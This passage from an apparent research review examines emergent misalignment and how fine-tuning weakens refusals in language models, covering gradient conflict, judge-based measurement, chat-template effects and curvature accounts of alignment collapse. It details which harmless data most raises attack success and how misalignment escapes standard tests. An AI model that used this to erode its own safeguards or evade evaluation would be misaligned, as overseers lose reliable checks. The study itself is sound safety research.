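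Rao and colleagues conclude that the rapid realignment largely disappeared once answer lengths matched, but the result they describe in most detail is the narrower one that the immunity disappeared. They do not establish why length matters. One possible reason is that longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones.

Other data suggest that realignment is not limited to this setup. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misaligned the same Qwen model with 12 datasets that combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. They then trained each misaligned model on good answers from every combination. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, even when the task differed from the one that had caused it. The experiment does not show how quickly realignment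 happens or whether it lasts.

### A sudden turn in the weights

Edward Turner and colleagues also reported a "phase transition" in models with a single rank-1 adapter. According to a summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned its misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps, and the change was visible in both the weights and the behavior. Such a sudden change would be a convenient sign that fine-tuning had reorganized something inside the model.

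Rao and colleagues looked for the turn with the same measure. If $v_t$ is an adapter vector at training step $t$, the measure compares the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later, both relative to the current one:

$$c_t = \cos(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t).$$

Suppose the adapter vector has only two numbers.

| Path of the weights | Five steps earlier | Now | Five steps later | $c_t$ |
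|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 |
| Right-angle turn | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Full reversal | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | +1 |

In the second row, the two differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0. A spike in $c_t$ therefore means the weights have started moving in a different direction.

Rao and colleagues found that the measure spiked around step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly without a comparable single spike, whether the model was becoming better or worse. They conclude that the weights contain no reliable signature of misalignment.

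The comparison has a flaw because the rotation curves come from runs with one rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment rates come from runs with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Rao and colleagues report similar oscillations in both setups, but a fair test would measure rotation and misalignment in the same run.

The measure is also a poor guide to behavior in principle. Suppose misalignment in the toy example equals the first number. On the straight path, misalignment rises from 0 to 2 although $c_t$ stays at −1. If the weights instead go from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and back, $c_t$ reaches +1 while misalignment stays at 0. Neither the presence nor the absence of a spike therefore establishes whether the representation changed. Rao and colleagues also measured adapter weights rather than activations, in one model and mostly on one dataset, so their result is stronger evidence against this particular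 signature than against internal change in general.

A signal in the weights could also appear before the behavior it predicts. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch in which behavior changed well after the gradient's overall size had peaked. But such a delay doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because Rao and colleagues found no clear gradient peak, apart from one around step 200 that they consider spurious. The explanation would also have to predict the length of the delay, since otherwise almost any earlier spike could count as a warning.

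### Misalignment that depends on format

The questions in the standard misalignment test look like ordinary chat, as do many of the datasets that produce the most misalignment, so the effect may depend on this resemblance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by changing the format of the training data while keeping the content. One dataset, for example, contains harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind of music, and the function returns out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues also turned insecure code into conversations about coding. Data in the form of advice produced more misalignment than data in the form of code, and changing the format alone lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

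They could also predict which questions would get harmful answers. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged its activations, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

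The −0.73 correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues report the layer where it was strongest. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data did not have this problem. In a related finding, Askin and colleagues report that misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine is therefore more likely to misbehave when it tutors in finance than when it summarizes a medical text.

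Format also matters for the shared misalignment direction that Soligo and colleagues found. Li and colleagues computed such directions for models trained on different datasets and compared them, averaging over layers:

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
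| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing that model's own direction reduced it.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single direction behind all emergent misalignment, but they are compatible with several directions that have similar effects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment also suggested this, because misalignment returned through features they had not blocked. The original model's activations predict the harm so well that the effect seems to depend on representations that existed before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation partly because models prompted to play an evil character show no such relation with distance. That shows a difference between fine-tuning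 and prompting, but fine-tuning could still activate a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble its training data.

### Tokens of the chat template

The most specific version of the format argument concerns the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn and the assistant's reply begin. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues propose that these tokens carry the misalignment. A training example about insecure code and a test question about philosophy use the same template, so if fine-tuning attaches the bad behavior to the template, the model will also show that behavior on any other question that uses it.

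The evidence for the hypothesis comes from small changes to the template and from activation patching. If the template carries the misalignment, changing the template slightly should make the model behave better on the same question. Copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at only the template positions should do the same.

Either result could have another explanation. An altered template makes the whole prompt less like the training data, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could weaken the effect. Altering the user's question by a similar amount would help control for this. Patching the tokens just before the reply is hard to interpret because their activations contain information from the whole question, and the patch replaces all of it. Patching the tokens that open the user's turn would give a cleaner test. Their activations cannot contain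 information about the question, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens.

Even if the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning still changes the inside of the model. The template is the same before and after fine-tuning, so a different response to it must come from changed weights, and patching at its tokens can work only if the activations there have changed too. But the change would be narrower than a new representation of harm, because the model would have learned to behave badly in a certain kind of conversation. OpenAI's follow-up study is consistent with this, since the feature that weakened most after training on bad advice is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

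Such a narrow change would also be easy to miss. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on the educational control looked nearly harmless until the test questions resembled the training data. Similarly, a developer who tests a model with a different template from the one used in training could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

### How the judge and the threshold move the rates

Most reported rates of emergent misalignment rely on a judge, a second language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and rules, and the misalignment rate for a Llama model trained on unpopular tastes ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

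Much of the variation came from answers exactly on the threshold. In a model trained on legal data, 26.9% of answers were misaligned if a score of 30 counted as aligned, and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned, so about 15% of answers must have scored exactly 30. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's likely scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a score of 30 has a probability of 60% and a score of 40 has a probability of 40%, the average is 34, which counts as aligned under either rule. With this method, the legal model's misalignment rate was 32.7% under both rules.

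They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two harmless datasets, one of unpopular tastes and one of correct answers that mention things like manure or stool samples. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned. They cite another study in which the rate was 4.0% for a model trained on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment. But the harmless datasets may have a real effect. In Li and colleagues' Qwen models, training on unpopular tastes produced nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice.

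Several of the same researchers then built the benchmark in which Domingues and colleagues compared 104 fine-tuned models with their originals. They report each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{original}}}{1 - r_{\text{original}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of a given misbehavior. A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, gives $0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5$. Averaged over eight kinds of misbehavior, the shift was 0.23 after training on data known to cause misalignment and −0.02 after training on aligned control data. In all but one dataset, the control answers were replies to the same prompts. This contrast is strong evidence that emergent misalignment is real and depends on what the training answers contain.

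The comparisons between models were also stable. Two judges from different companies gave the same ranking of the eight original models by susceptibility to misalignment. Across 15 combinations of thresholds, no model moved by more than one place, and the average shifts changed little. These results are compatible with Gupta and colleagues' findings, because a judge that scores leniently does so for both the original and the fine-tuned model. Domingues and colleagues also averaged over the judge's likely scores, which avoids most of the problems at the threshold.

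Agreement between the two judges does not show that they are accurate, because they may share the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.80 but with a human annotator at only about 0.60. These figures are not directly comparable, because the human comparison deliberately included more difficult answers.

Lost ability could also be mistaken for misalignment, since a model that has forgotten a fact may give a false answer, which the benchmark counts as hallucination. Lost ability seems to explain little of the overall effect. The models trained on harmful data lost 1.4 percentage points on tests of ability, while the controls gained 0.1, and losses of ability correlated only weakly with misbehavior. Ministral-3-14B is the main exception, because it became the most misaligned and also lost 6.7 points. In Qwen3-8B, the share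 of coherent answers fell by 27 points. The misalignment score excludes incoherent answers, so for this model it describes a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set.

Measurement can hide misalignment as well as exaggerate it. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0% on the original eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger benchmark. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at intervals during training and found that misalignment appeared late. Stopping before it appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the coding task, so they call emergent misalignment an avoidable artefact of training for too long. But under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version, so something had already changed before the standard test detected it. The early-stopped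 DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted those prompts about as well as its secure-code counterpart, so stopping early may have prevented the change in that model.

### Models that are unusually easy to read

Researchers often study misbehavior in "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, such as those Turner and colleagues built. If the training method makes the behavior unusually easy to find inside such a model, the mechanism may look simpler than it would in a model that acquired the behavior by accident.

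Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models of about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods to instil three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify each quirk from the model's activations on unrelated text. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

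The results varied widely with the training method, the data and the original model, even though the quirks were equally strong. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation is unlikely to be due to chance. The quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues built them into the model's normal preference training than when they added them afterwards. They were harder still to find in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers, where the oracle identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

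This is a reason for caution about the clean directions in Turner and colleagues' models, which learned their behavior from narrow datasets after normal training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such models should also have natural activations on ordinary prompts, and its survey of earlier work does not list this among the things Turner and colleagues measured. However, the quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* were harmless, and the models were far smaller than most of those used to study emergent misalignment. A quirk that is hard to read could also have the same mechanism as an easy one but a weaker signal. The results of *The Model Organism Lottery* are therefore a reason to repeat the experiments with other training methods, but they don't show that the directions already found are unimportant.

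### Which earlier claims survive

These objections most weaken the claim that one general direction underlies emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment in a model trained on sports advice by removing a direction found in a model trained on medical advice, and that result still holds. But both datasets are advice, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the direction would not transfer to a model trained on code.

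Fast realignment is also weaker evidence than it seemed. Wang and colleagues did realign their model with 120 examples, but researchers should repeat the experiment with answers of matched length before using its speed to infer what survived inside the model. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, which is a separate case. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect of their risky training on a benchmark of harmful requests, so their experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

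Small absolute rates also need more caution. Drake and Eberstadt's transplanted persona direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, but changing the judge or threshold can shift the rate by more than that. The figure is informative only when compared with the rate for the same model without the transplant, scored by the same judge.

Larger effects within a single study are much less likely to be artefacts of measurement. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, for example, a change of judge could alter the figures but would be very unlikely to remove the contrast between penalizing their chosen features and penalizing random ones. The same is true of many of the steering experiments, which compare the same model with and without an intervention.

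The evidence on weakened refusals is mostly unaffected. Cao and colleagues probed the activations directly, so the choice of judge cannot change the distance they measured between harmful and harmless requests. But answer length may matter here too, since the harmless examples that weakened refusals most in *DataShield* tended to have longer answers.

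## Whether training examples pull against safety: evidence from gradients

Fine-tuning on some harmless datasets severely weakens a model's refusals, while fine-tuning on others hardly affects them. A common explanation is gradient conflict, in which the weight change that helps the model learn a harmless example also makes it less likely to refuse.

### How one example affects another

The formula for how a fine-tuning step affects safety also works for single examples. An example $z$ with loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ has the per-example gradient $g(z) = \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$, and one training step on $z$ changes the loss on another example $z'$ by approximately

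$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\; g(z) \cdot g(z').$$

If the dot product of the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ is negative, learning $z$ makes the model worse on $z'$. Researchers usually report gradient similarity as a cosine, which does not depend on the lengths of the gradients. An example conflicts with safety if its gradient has negative similarity to the gradients of refusals.

Suppose a model has only two weights. $w_1$ is its general tendency to answer, and $w_2$ is how strongly a harmful request suppresses that tendency. The score for answering, $s$, is $w_1$ on a harmless request and $w_1 - w_2$ on a harmful one. The model answers with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$, it answers the harmless request 73% of the time and the harmful one 12% of the time.

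The gradient for answering the harmless request is $(-0.27,\, 0)$, because $w_2$ does not affect that answer. The gradient for refusing the harmful request is $(0.12,\, -0.12)$. Their dot product is −0.032 and their cosine is −0.71, so a step of size 1 on the harmless example should raise the refusal loss by about 0.032. The step raises $w_1$ to 1.27 and the refusal loss from 0.127 to 0.163, an actual increase of 0.036. Once further training pushes $w_1$ above 3, the model answers the harmful request more often than not, even though $w_2$ has not changed and the training data contained nothing harmful.

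In this model, the training data conflicts with the safety gradient. The claim that fine-tuning changes the safety gradient itself is separate. After the first step, the refusal gradient is $(0.15,\, -0.15)$. It is longer than before because refusals have become less certain, but it points in the same direction. Its length changes whenever the probability of a refusal changes. Restructuring would be a more natural explanation if the direction changed, so that refusals depended on different weights.

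### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) provided the best-known evidence that training examples can pull against safety. The researchers ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients or activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning the model on 100 highly ranked Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 66.5% with the gradient ranking and 71.0% with the activation ranking, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples.

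The gradient ranking worked more consistently across datasets than the activation ranking. Among math word problems, those with activations most similar to those of harmful examples did less damage than the least similar (18.3% compared with 47.3%). When the problems were ranked by gradient similarity instead, the most similar did more damage, at 53.4% compared with 19.4% for the least similar.

An example's similarity to harmful answers doesn't show whether it conflicts with refusals. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers, the lowest-ranked examples led to 53.1% attack success, more than the 46.6% for the highest-ranked. When the ranking also took into account the gradients of safe answers, the lowest-ranked examples were nearly harmless, at 3.8%. In the two-weight model, complying and refusing have opposite gradients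 because they are the only options. A real model has other possible responses, so training can make both less likely at once.

The similarities were also tiny. The gradients of random Alpaca examples had an average cosine of −0.04 with those of harmful examples, so training on them should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, but attack success rose from 0% to 13%.

### Fine-tuning on low-conflict data

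If conflict breaks refusals, training on the examples with the least conflict should leave refusals mostly intact. Guo and colleagues tested this by training all the weights of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. They chose the examples at random or took those ranked lowest by one of two methods, one based on work by He and colleagues and one that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning.

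| Version of the model | Random examples | Lowest-ranked, He method | Lowest-ranked, Guan method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Attack success exceeded 52% in every case. In the version with the most safety training, the examples ranked lowest by the Guan method did more damage than random ones. This 7-point difference may be noise, since Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed made fine-tuned models differ by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

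Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how badly refusals collapse but is not necessary for the collapse. In their introduction, they go further and say the results rule out conflict as the primary cause. That claim is too strong, because the lowest-ranked examples may not have been low in conflict. For the He method, they ranked examples only by similarity to harmful answers. In the original experiments, the lowest-ranked examples from this version led to 53.1% attack success, close to the 53% to 55% here. The Guan method selects examples with unusual gradients, which may not be the ones that conflict with refusals.

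A ranking made before training may also become inaccurate as the weights change. The dot product predicts the effect of one small step, but this training was intense enough to lower the original Llama model's MMLU score as well. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns updates that start perpendicular to safety-critical directions toward them during training.

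Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that the choice of data can matter much more than this when training uses LoRA. They ranked examples by comparing the weight change each would cause with two reference changes, one from training the model on harmful answers and the other from training it to prefer safe ones. They then fine-tuned on five sets of 1,000 examples, taken from the top to the bottom of the ranking. The table shows attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca with this ranking and with the gradient ranking of He and colleagues.

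| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reference weight changes | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| He gradient method | 33.1% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 37.6% | 26.7% |

Across three models and two datasets, the lowest-risk sets under the new ranking led to attack success of only 0.2% to 4.7%. So training on 1,000 harmless examples doesn't necessarily break refusals, at least with LoRA. The He method ranked the five sets correctly in only one of six cases, even though it included safe answers this time. Its earlier success at finding nearly harmless examples therefore does not seem to generalize well, and a failed prediction from one gradient ranking is weak evidence about whether training examples conflict with safety in general.

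Wang and colleagues also used their LoRA-based ranking to choose data for training all the weights of Qwen3-8B. Attack success was 10.7% after training on the highest-risk set and 2.6% after training on the lowest-risk set. But the learning rate was a tenth of the one Guo and colleagues used, and even the riskiest data did little damage. Using the new ranking at the higher learning rate would show whether low-conflict data can still preserve refusals.

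Answer length also distorts these rankings. Without a correction for the size of the weight change, short answers received higher risk scores, even though they did not always do more damage. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, leaving out the correction reduced the gap in attack success between the highest-risk and lowest-risk sets from 69 points to 13.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights during ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the harmful reference change but barely moved in either direction along the safe one. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning does more than reverse safety training. However, the harmful reference and the harmless fine-tunes both came from training on written answers, while the safe reference came from training on preferences between answers. Part of the movement may be common to all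 training on written answers. A reference change from training on written refusals would help separate this shared movement from movement toward harm.

### Removing the examples or the conflict

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing damaging data helps, using Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples for training chat models. They compared the gradient of each example with the gradients of unsafe answers, removed the most similar 20%, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. For comparison, they had a language model rate every example in Tulu 3 for safety and removed the 20% it rated worst.

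They then trained three small models and attacked them with GCG, the automated search for text that stops a model from refusing. The table shows attack success, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by the judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

SafeTulu also did better than removing the same amount of data at random, and scores on knowledge, coding and math mostly stayed close to those of the full dataset. This is good causal evidence that the examples selected by gradient made the models easier to attack. The effect was consistent across three model families, although all the gradients came from a single 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

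Still, most of the successful attacks remained. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% of the data brought attack success back up to 39%, slightly above the rate without filtering. Reddy and colleagues suggest that removing too much data starts to discard examples that support safety. The removed examples they show include a plain refusal of a harmful request, so similarity to unsafe answers seems to depend partly on the topic. The experiment supports filtering by gradient, but it does not show that every removed example conflicted with refusals.

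A more direct test is to keep the data and remove the conflict from each training step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They first found that safety gradients lie in a few directions, while gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many more, and that the two often oppose each other. Their method subtracts the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety directions. It preserved task performance and nearly all of the original safety, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

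In the two-weight model, the step on the harmless example changes the weights by $(0.27,\, 0)$. Subtracting the part that raises the refusal loss leaves $(0.13,\, 0.13)$. Both weights rise by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ and the model's refusals don't change. The score for answering harmless requests still rises, but half as much.

This result suggests that conflict along a few directions causes much of the damage to refusals, at least in the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. If almost any drift in the weights broke refusals, subtracting those directions should offer little protection, because most of the drift would remain.

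### What the safety gradient consists of

The safety gradient may lie in so few directions partly because refusals are worded so similarly. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradient from a single refusal example closely matched the gradient from a whole batch. This match is more likely if all the refusals train the model to begin with "I'm sorry" than if each one teaches it something different about harm.

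*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) separated the effect of refusals from that of requests by pairing the same 200 harmless requests with helpful answers and then with refusals. The ten strongest directions accounted for 29% of the gradients' total squared length with helpful answers and 57% with refusals. Much of the concentration therefore comes from the refusals, even when the requests are harmless. The gradients for refusing harmful requests remained concentrated after controls for this effect, so the wording of refusals does not fully explain the concentration.

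The conflict with the safety gradient could therefore be largely about stock phrases. Training on helpful answers makes openings like "I'm sorry" less likely, and if that effect is general, it will also change responses to harmful requests. This happens in the two-weight model, where $w_1$ rises and the harm-sensitive weight $w_2$ stays the same. Gradient conflict is thus compatible with the rerouting view, although Guo and colleagues present the two as competing explanations.

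The safety gradient may also depend on the data used for the original safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2 base models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They chose safety examples whose activations were either similar or dissimilar to those of the later fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on summaries of chat conversations, a 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 80.3% of requests when its safety examples were similar to the fine-tuning data, and to 70.0% when they were dissimilar.

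The gap overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because models trained on similar safety data were already about 6 points more harmful on average beforehand. The two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model started out almost equal, and the gap after fine-tuning was 5 points on Alpaca and 3 points on the chat summaries. Differences this small could come from the random seed, although most of the comparisons went in the same direction.

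Hsiung and colleagues propose that similar data activate the same internal pathways, so gradients concentrate on the weights that encode safety. They measured the similarity of activations, not gradients, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Similar activations do not necessarily produce conflicting gradients, because two examples can use the same weights and push them in the same direction.

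### Whether fine-tuning changes the safety gradient

The most direct test for a changed safety gradient would be to compute the gradients of the same refusals before and after fine-tuning and compare their directions. Some indirect evidence suggests that the direction largely survives. *LSSF* describes a method that extracts the main components of the weight change from safety training and adds them to a fine-tuned model. This restored much of the lost safety, so moving the weights in the old direction still made the model safer. *LSSF* also reports that these components stayed stable during fine-tuning.

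Giordani compared the gradients of the insecure-code examples with those of the educational control, which has the same answers but different requests. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gradients tended to be similar within each dataset but were often perpendicular or opposed between the two. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent behind the request, and that training on the two datasets would take it along different, possibly opposite, paths.

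The opposition may arise because Giordani subtracted the gradients' average before comparing them. Suppose every insecure example has the gradient $(10,\, 1)$ and every educational example has $(10,\, -1)$. These are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10,\, 0)$, leaves $(0,\, 1)$ and $(0,\, -1)$, which are exact opposites. Training on either dataset would still move the weights in nearly the same direction.

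The separation between the datasets is more credible than the opposition, but it may not reflect intent. A weight matrix's gradient depends on its input activations, which carry information about the request, so any consistent difference in wording could separate the datasets. Rewording the requests without changing their purpose would show how much of the separation comes from wording.

Giordani also measured only one weight matrix, in the final attention layer, and only in the model before it learned to write insecure code. His comparison is therefore about how requests shape the training signal, and it cannot show that fine-tuning changed the safety gradient. Because he compared the two datasets only with each other, it also does not show that either conflicts with safety.

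### Gradients before and after misalignment

Reddy and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, using the gradients of harmful answers instead of refusals. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, and collected misaligned answers that each gave to questions unrelated to code. They then computed gradients for these answers, for the 6,000 insecure-code examples, and for 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the misaligned answers.

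The AUC summarizes the scores as the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish the two kinds of code, and 1 means every insecure example scores higher than every secure one.

| Model | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 0.431 | 0.865 |

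The gradient similarities measured before fine-tuning are a problem for a simple conflict explanation of emergent misalignment. The original model's gradients determine the first training steps, and in Mistral, insecure code had gradients slightly less similar to those of misaligned answers than secure code did. If the pull toward misaligned answers comes from gradients like these, it must have developed during training. However, Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers, so they could have missed a link that existed in other layers before training.

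In Mistral, the link became much stronger after fine-tuning. In Qwen, the change is too small to mean much, because a smaller, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an AUC of 0.590 without any training on insecure code. The link in Qwen also depended on which misaligned answers the researchers used. When they replaced Qwen's own answers with Mistral's, the fine-tuned Qwen model's AUC fell to 0.247, meaning that secure code scored higher most of the time. The fine-tuned Mistral model still reached 0.832 with Qwen's answers.

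Even the Mistral result might be unrelated to misalignment. Both fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and training on an example changes its gradient because the model has already learned much of it. The misaligned answers also came from the fine-tuned models, so they were probably more likely under those models than under the originals. Testing on insecure examples held out of training would remove the difference in prior exposure. A model fine-tuned on secure code would be another useful control, because it should not show the same link if misalignment is the cause.

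Suppose the change in Mistral survives these controls. It would still not show that fine-tuning had restructured the model's representations. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the activation entering the matrix and $\delta$ measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta \cdot \delta')\,(x \cdot x').$$

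The similarity can therefore rise because the activations become more alike, because the error signals $\delta$ do, or both.

The activations can become more alike solely because a feature they share gets stronger. For example, let the activation be $(1,\, 0,\, p)$ for an insecure-code example and $(0,\, 1,\, p)$ for a misaligned answer about something else. The first two numbers represent code and the other topic, and $p$ is the strength of an existing persona feature that both share. If the error signals are identical, the cosine between the two gradients is $p^2/(1+p^2)$. Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 2 increases the cosine from 0.04 to 0.80 without changing any feature's direction or meaning.

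Reddy and colleagues' method already stores a compressed version of each of the two factors separately, so comparing each factor on its own would show which one changed in Mistral. If only the activations became more similar, the next test would be whether the added similarity lies along persona features that existed before fine-tuning. A change in the error signals would point instead to the later layers, which determine how a change in the matrix's output affects the answer.

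## Whether fine-tuning changes how sensitive safety behaviour is to further training

The safety gradient predicts the effect of one small update, but the effect of many updates also depends on curvature. Fine-tuning could therefore leave a model's current answers unchanged but make its refusals easier to remove with further training.

### Fisher information and sharpness

Researchers often measure this sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix. For a set of prompts $x$ and answers $y$ that the model itself generates, it is

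$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta)\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta)^\top\right].$$

A small update $\Delta\theta$ changes the distribution of the model's answers by approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that gives the curvature along it. A step of length $\alpha$ along an eigenvector changes the answers by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$, so a step ten times as long has 100 times the effect. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

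In the two-weight model from the previous section, the probability $q$ of answering a harmful request depends only on $w_1 - w_2$. The Fisher matrix for that request is

$$F = q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$, $q$ is 0.12 and the eigenvalues are 0.21 and 0. The sharp direction is $(1,\,-1)$, which raises one weight and lowers the other. The model is flat along $(1,\,1)$, because raising both weights equally leaves its refusals unchanged.

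### How drift could lead to a fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, which Max Springer and colleagues posted in February 2026, uses the Fisher matrix to explain how harmless fine-tuning could break safety even if its first steps avoid the sensitive directions. They start from an aligned model with weights $\theta^*$ and treat its answers to safety prompts as ideal. The safety loss is the KL divergence between those answers and the fine-tuned model's. This loss starts at zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero. Treating the original answers as ideal therefore removes the first-order conflict examined in the previous section. It also means that any change in the answers raises the loss, even a change to firmer refusals.

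If the update has a component of length $\delta$ within the sharpest directions, and the smallest eigenvalue among those directions is $\lambda$, the safety loss is at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$.

The next step is to work out how far fine-tuning moves the weights in those directions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move. If the steps are very small, training follows $\dot\theta = -g(\theta)$. Differentiating again gives an acceleration of $-H\dot\theta = Hg$. After a training time $t$, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights have moved by

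$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3).$$

The first term is a straight line, and the second bends it. Springer and colleagues then state an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts:

- low rank: nearly all of the safety curvature lies in a few directions
- initial orthogonality: the gradient $g$ has a component of at most $\varepsilon$ in those directions
- curvature coupling: the acceleration $Hg$ has a component of at least $\gamma$ in them

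If we weight both components by the sharpness of the directions, the weighted movement into the sensitive directions is at least

$$\frac{\gamma t^2}{2} - \varepsilon t,$$

apart from terms of third order. The safety loss is half the square of the weighted movement. Once the drift dominates, it comes to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the loss by 16.

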